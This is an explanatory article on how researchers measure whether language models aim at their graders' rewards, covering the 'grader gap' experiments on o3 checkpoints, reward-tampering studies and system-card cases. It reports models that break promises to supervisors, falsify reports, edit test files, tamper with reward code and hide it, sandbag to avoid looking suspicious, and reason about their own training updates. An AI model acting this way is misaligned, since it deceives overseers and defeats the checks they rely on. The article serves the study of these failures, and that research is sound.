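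The final design removes this ambiguity by giving the two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The researchers also tested the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership, who represent the developers, and against the fictional European law, which they expected to matter least.

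### The grader gap

Let f be a style, such as comprehensions, and R the share of answers that use it. The *grader gap* is:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second copy 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the direction the grader prefers. A model that followed its users' preferences would produce rates of about 40% and 70%, a gap of −30 points. A model that ignored both the grader's and the users' preferences would produce the same rate in both copies, so its gap would be 0 no matter how high that rate was.

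Percentage points are a poor unit for rates near 0% or 100%. A four-point rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while one from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On this scale, 70% and 40% are 1.25 apart.

Before using the method on a model whose goal was unknown, the researchers tested it on three models whose goals they had chosen. These were versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and the users was 81 points on comprehensions.

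The test did worse on the version trained to please users. On three of four sets of tasks, that model's gap leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had taken hold least well. Their explanation is plausible, and the gap did move towards users compared with the original. But if they are right, changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

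### Four checkpoints of one training run

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 at length with reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities. Højmark and colleagues took four *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of a run without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairings of the four parties and two directions per pairing. They then gave the fine-tuned copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

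On average, the gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in all three pairings that included the grader. The estimated probability of a real increase rounds to 100.0% for each. The gaps in the other three pairings changed comparatively little, though the one between users and European law probably grew too (98% probability). If reinforcement learning had only made the model more responsive to whatever it had read, the gaps in all six pairings should have changed by similar amounts.

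The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python problems, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown was only 17%. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that such tasks may give the model less reason to think about graders, or may not lead it to recall the documents.

The last possibility matters for the whole result, because a late checkpoint might simply remember the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the preferences accurately when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often during the tasks. Among the 20% of responses with the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the rate of such mentions rose from about 1% to 11%. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. This is a fair check, but it rests on little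 data, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten task sets.

They also ruled out longer reasoning as the cause and found the same trend in plain percentage points. They did not rule out that a better programmer might associate questions of style more closely with graders than with users or company leaders. As a next step, they suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

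All four checkpoints had learned from the same text before this training run began, so that text can't by itself explain why the gap grew. The model may still have got the idea of a grader from it. The result therefore provides part of the evidence that Turner's argument requires from defenders of the reward hypothesis. Beliefs about what earns reward changed what the model did, and training strengthened the effect. But the result comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short tasks.

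### A broken promise

To test a more serious conflict than the choice of quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model needed a certain tool to complete a coding task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool.

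| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In log-odds, the effect grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

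The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not create the dishonesty behind the 87%. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty hardly changed its behaviour, whereas learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from lying. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate substantially. The researchers suspect that reading so much about promises made honesty more prominent, whichever party favoured it.

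The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. An honest answer from the late checkpoint would therefore have been weak evidence of honesty, because the model's answer depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where the models could edit the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, so the two models are a useful check on the method.

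| Model | Average gap on comprehensions before training to hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training and reasoned more openly about reward, so the difference between the two models somewhat supports the measurement.

This experiment also helps test whether hacking is a collection of narrow habits. A model that has learned only to edit test files should not switch to comprehensions after reading that a grader prefers them. The documents never mentioned the tricks that either model had learned. For gpt-oss-120b at least, training on one kind of cheating seems to have produced a wider tendency to do what graders reward. Kimi's small increase is more consistent with narrow habits, although documents about OpenAI's graders and leaders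 may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

### The link that the gap measures

These results test only whether a model leans towards the grader's verdict or the more distal wishes of users or developers. They don't compare the verdict with the stored reward. In the documents, the grader gives higher scores to a certain style, so a model that wanted a passing verdict would respond the same way as one that wanted a high number in memory.

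The same method could test whether a model aims at the grader's verdict or at the stored reward. Documents could describe a training system with a fault that makes it store a 1 when the grader fails a piece of work and a 0 when the grader passes it. A model that aims at the verdict would still try to pass, while one that aims at the stored reward would try to fail. None of the experiments described here did this.

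The gap also doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that wants paperclips would also follow the grader if it thought good scores would get it deployed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both cases. Their definition extends beyond reward in training to include seeking approval from evaluators and from monitors in deployment. They treat the tendency as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since the same model may follow its grader when it writes code and ignore it in conversation.

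### When the reward itself is within reach

Researchers can learn about the stored reward more directly by letting a model alter the code that computes it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the first well-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with political flattery. They then gave it access to a version of its own reward code, which it had never had in training.

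The model changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of them it also hid what it had done. A model that had been through none of the cheating tasks made no attempt in 100,000 trials. If that second model's true rate had been above 3 in 100,000, so many trials would very probably have produced at least one case, so the training seems to have raised the rate at least fortyfold. (The figure of 8 in 33,000 that Turner cites seems to refer to the same experiment, but it doesn't match Anthropic's own count.)

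These numbers give some support to both sides. After being rewarded for flattery and small deceptions, the model sometimes tampered with its own reward without further training, as we would expect if training generally pulls models towards the proximal end of the chain. But it left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. A model that aimed to maximize its reward and could work out how should have tampered nearly every time. Models in 2024 may often have failed to work this out, even though the researchers had told this one that it was in training and given it a private place to plan.

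Training the models to stop flattering greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. General harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how often models would tamper in realistic conditions.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the test with OpenAI models that had not trained on the cheating tasks. They found no tampering in 256 trials with o1-mini, 1,024 with GPT-4o and 10,240 with GPT-4o mini. At Anthropic's rate, those trials would produce on average about 0.4, 1.4 and 14 cases, so only the GPT-4o mini result provides much evidence of a lower rate.

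The researchers also let models see their low rewards and reflect on them before trying again. Reflection alone led models to cheat in several lesser ways but never to tamper. When the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on the cheating tasks using attempts improved by reflection, it tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. It never tampered when trained without reflection. This fits the earlier point that an algorithm can reinforce only what a model happens to try, but three small runs on one model can't establish it.

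None of these trials rewarded the tampering, because the researchers used the task only as a test. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied what happens when models can easily control their reward and training reinforces doing so. Their models performed a task and then graded their own work. In one condition that grade became the reward, and in another an outside measure set the reward.

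When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, summarised news articles and set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, quality was about 0.20. Only part of the exaggeration came from the incentive, since self-grades exceeded quality by 0.92 when they counted and still by 0.55 when they didn't. On arithmetic and on judging film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, models whose grades didn't count hardly overrated themselves.

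The update rule explains why the model neglected the summaries. The reward multiplies the update for the whole episode, so a grade of 1 reinforces whatever summary came before it, good or bad. A model could learn to neglect summaries through a growing habit of writing a high number, without any desire for reward. The experiment cleanly separates reward from quality, but the model's goal remains almost as uncertain as before.

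A direct route to reward can draw agents away from the behaviour that earns the most. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents could refill their own reward signal, which measured how well their needs were met. They kept their needs satisfied and left the task unsolved, although solving it was the best strategy in every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for refilling the signal brought them back to the task. These agents had settled for an easy way of getting some reward rather than strictly maximising it, which is a reason not to treat every case of interference with reward as evidence of a goal that fits reinforcement perfectly.

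### What models write about their graders

Researchers can also read what a model writes as it works. Højmark and colleagues collect examples from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

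That last case better fits Cotra's prediction that a capable model would aim for the score that survives any later audit, and it doesn't fit a model that aims only for the highest immediate score. But it would also fit a model that aimed mainly to avoid getting caught, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which of these two explanations is right.

Written reasoning has other weaknesses as evidence. A model may consider its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. The model therefore targeted the grader without mentioning it in at least 7% of transcripts. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

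OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about tests and oversight that comes from outside a task's story. By the end of capabilities training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also misjudge what its grader will reward. It may correctly recognise an alignment test and try to pass it, but fail because it wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

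Measurements of a model's internal activity avoid some of these problems. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited tasks differed from those of other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader while the model worked, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

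This intervention is the strongest of the observations because it shows that thinking about a grader helped the model earn reward. It doesn't show that reward was the model's goal. A conscientious employee who knows how the annual review works may get a lower rating after forgetting about it, even if a high rating was never their goal.

### A model that considers its own updates

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about something even closer to the weights than the stored reward. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard tests in which the model considered how training on its present actions might change later models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future,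 and it took this into account in deciding what to do. The tasks mentioned neither training nor future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning.

The model was therefore thinking about the weight update, which is nearer to reinforcement than any number in memory. But it appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared, rather than seeking reinforcement for its own sake. The model resembles the agent in Turner's essay that declines a reward because it foresees how the reward would change it. A schemer would need the same skill to protect a goal that its developers would reject, which is what worries Højmark and Newman.

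Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and metagaming during reinforcement learning. If so, a model can go from reasoning about what the grader rewards to reasoning about how the grade will change it, which may lead it away from reward. The evidence so far consists of occasional transcripts from a finished model, which can't show when this reasoning began or how much it affects what the model does. Researchers could look for the reasoning at successive checkpoints, as Højmark and Newman recommend. They could also offer a high reward for an action whose reinforcement would conflict with the model's preferences, and compare its choices when it believes that training will follow and when it believes that it won't.

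### Tests for each pair of targets

Some of the tests below are proposals that follow from the definitions of the targets, and nobody ran them in the experiments described here.

| Targets to separate | A test that would separate them | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome and human approval | Work that would please a reviewer but that the model knows to be faulty, with no grader to satisfy | No direct result |
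| Wishes of users or developers, and grader verdict | Train two copies of a model on opposite beliefs about who wants what | The grader's pull grew during o3's training, and the gap on promises rose from 16 to 78 points |
| Grader verdict and stored reward | Make the model believe that a fault stores the opposite of the verdict, or let it alter its reward code | Nobody has tried the first. In the second, a model that had trained on cheating tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials |
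| Stored reward and lasting influence on the weights | Honest tests, or a reward for an action that the model would not want reinforced | No controlled result. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about its updates |
| Reward as an end and reward as a means | Convince the model that reward no longer serves any further goal | The grader gap doesn't distinguish them |
| Stored reward and a goal that changes in 2040 | Train the model on documents that make it believe the date has passed | No direct result |
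| A general pull towards the grader and narrow habits of cheating | Change what the grader rewards to something unrelated to the known tricks | After training to hack, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5 |
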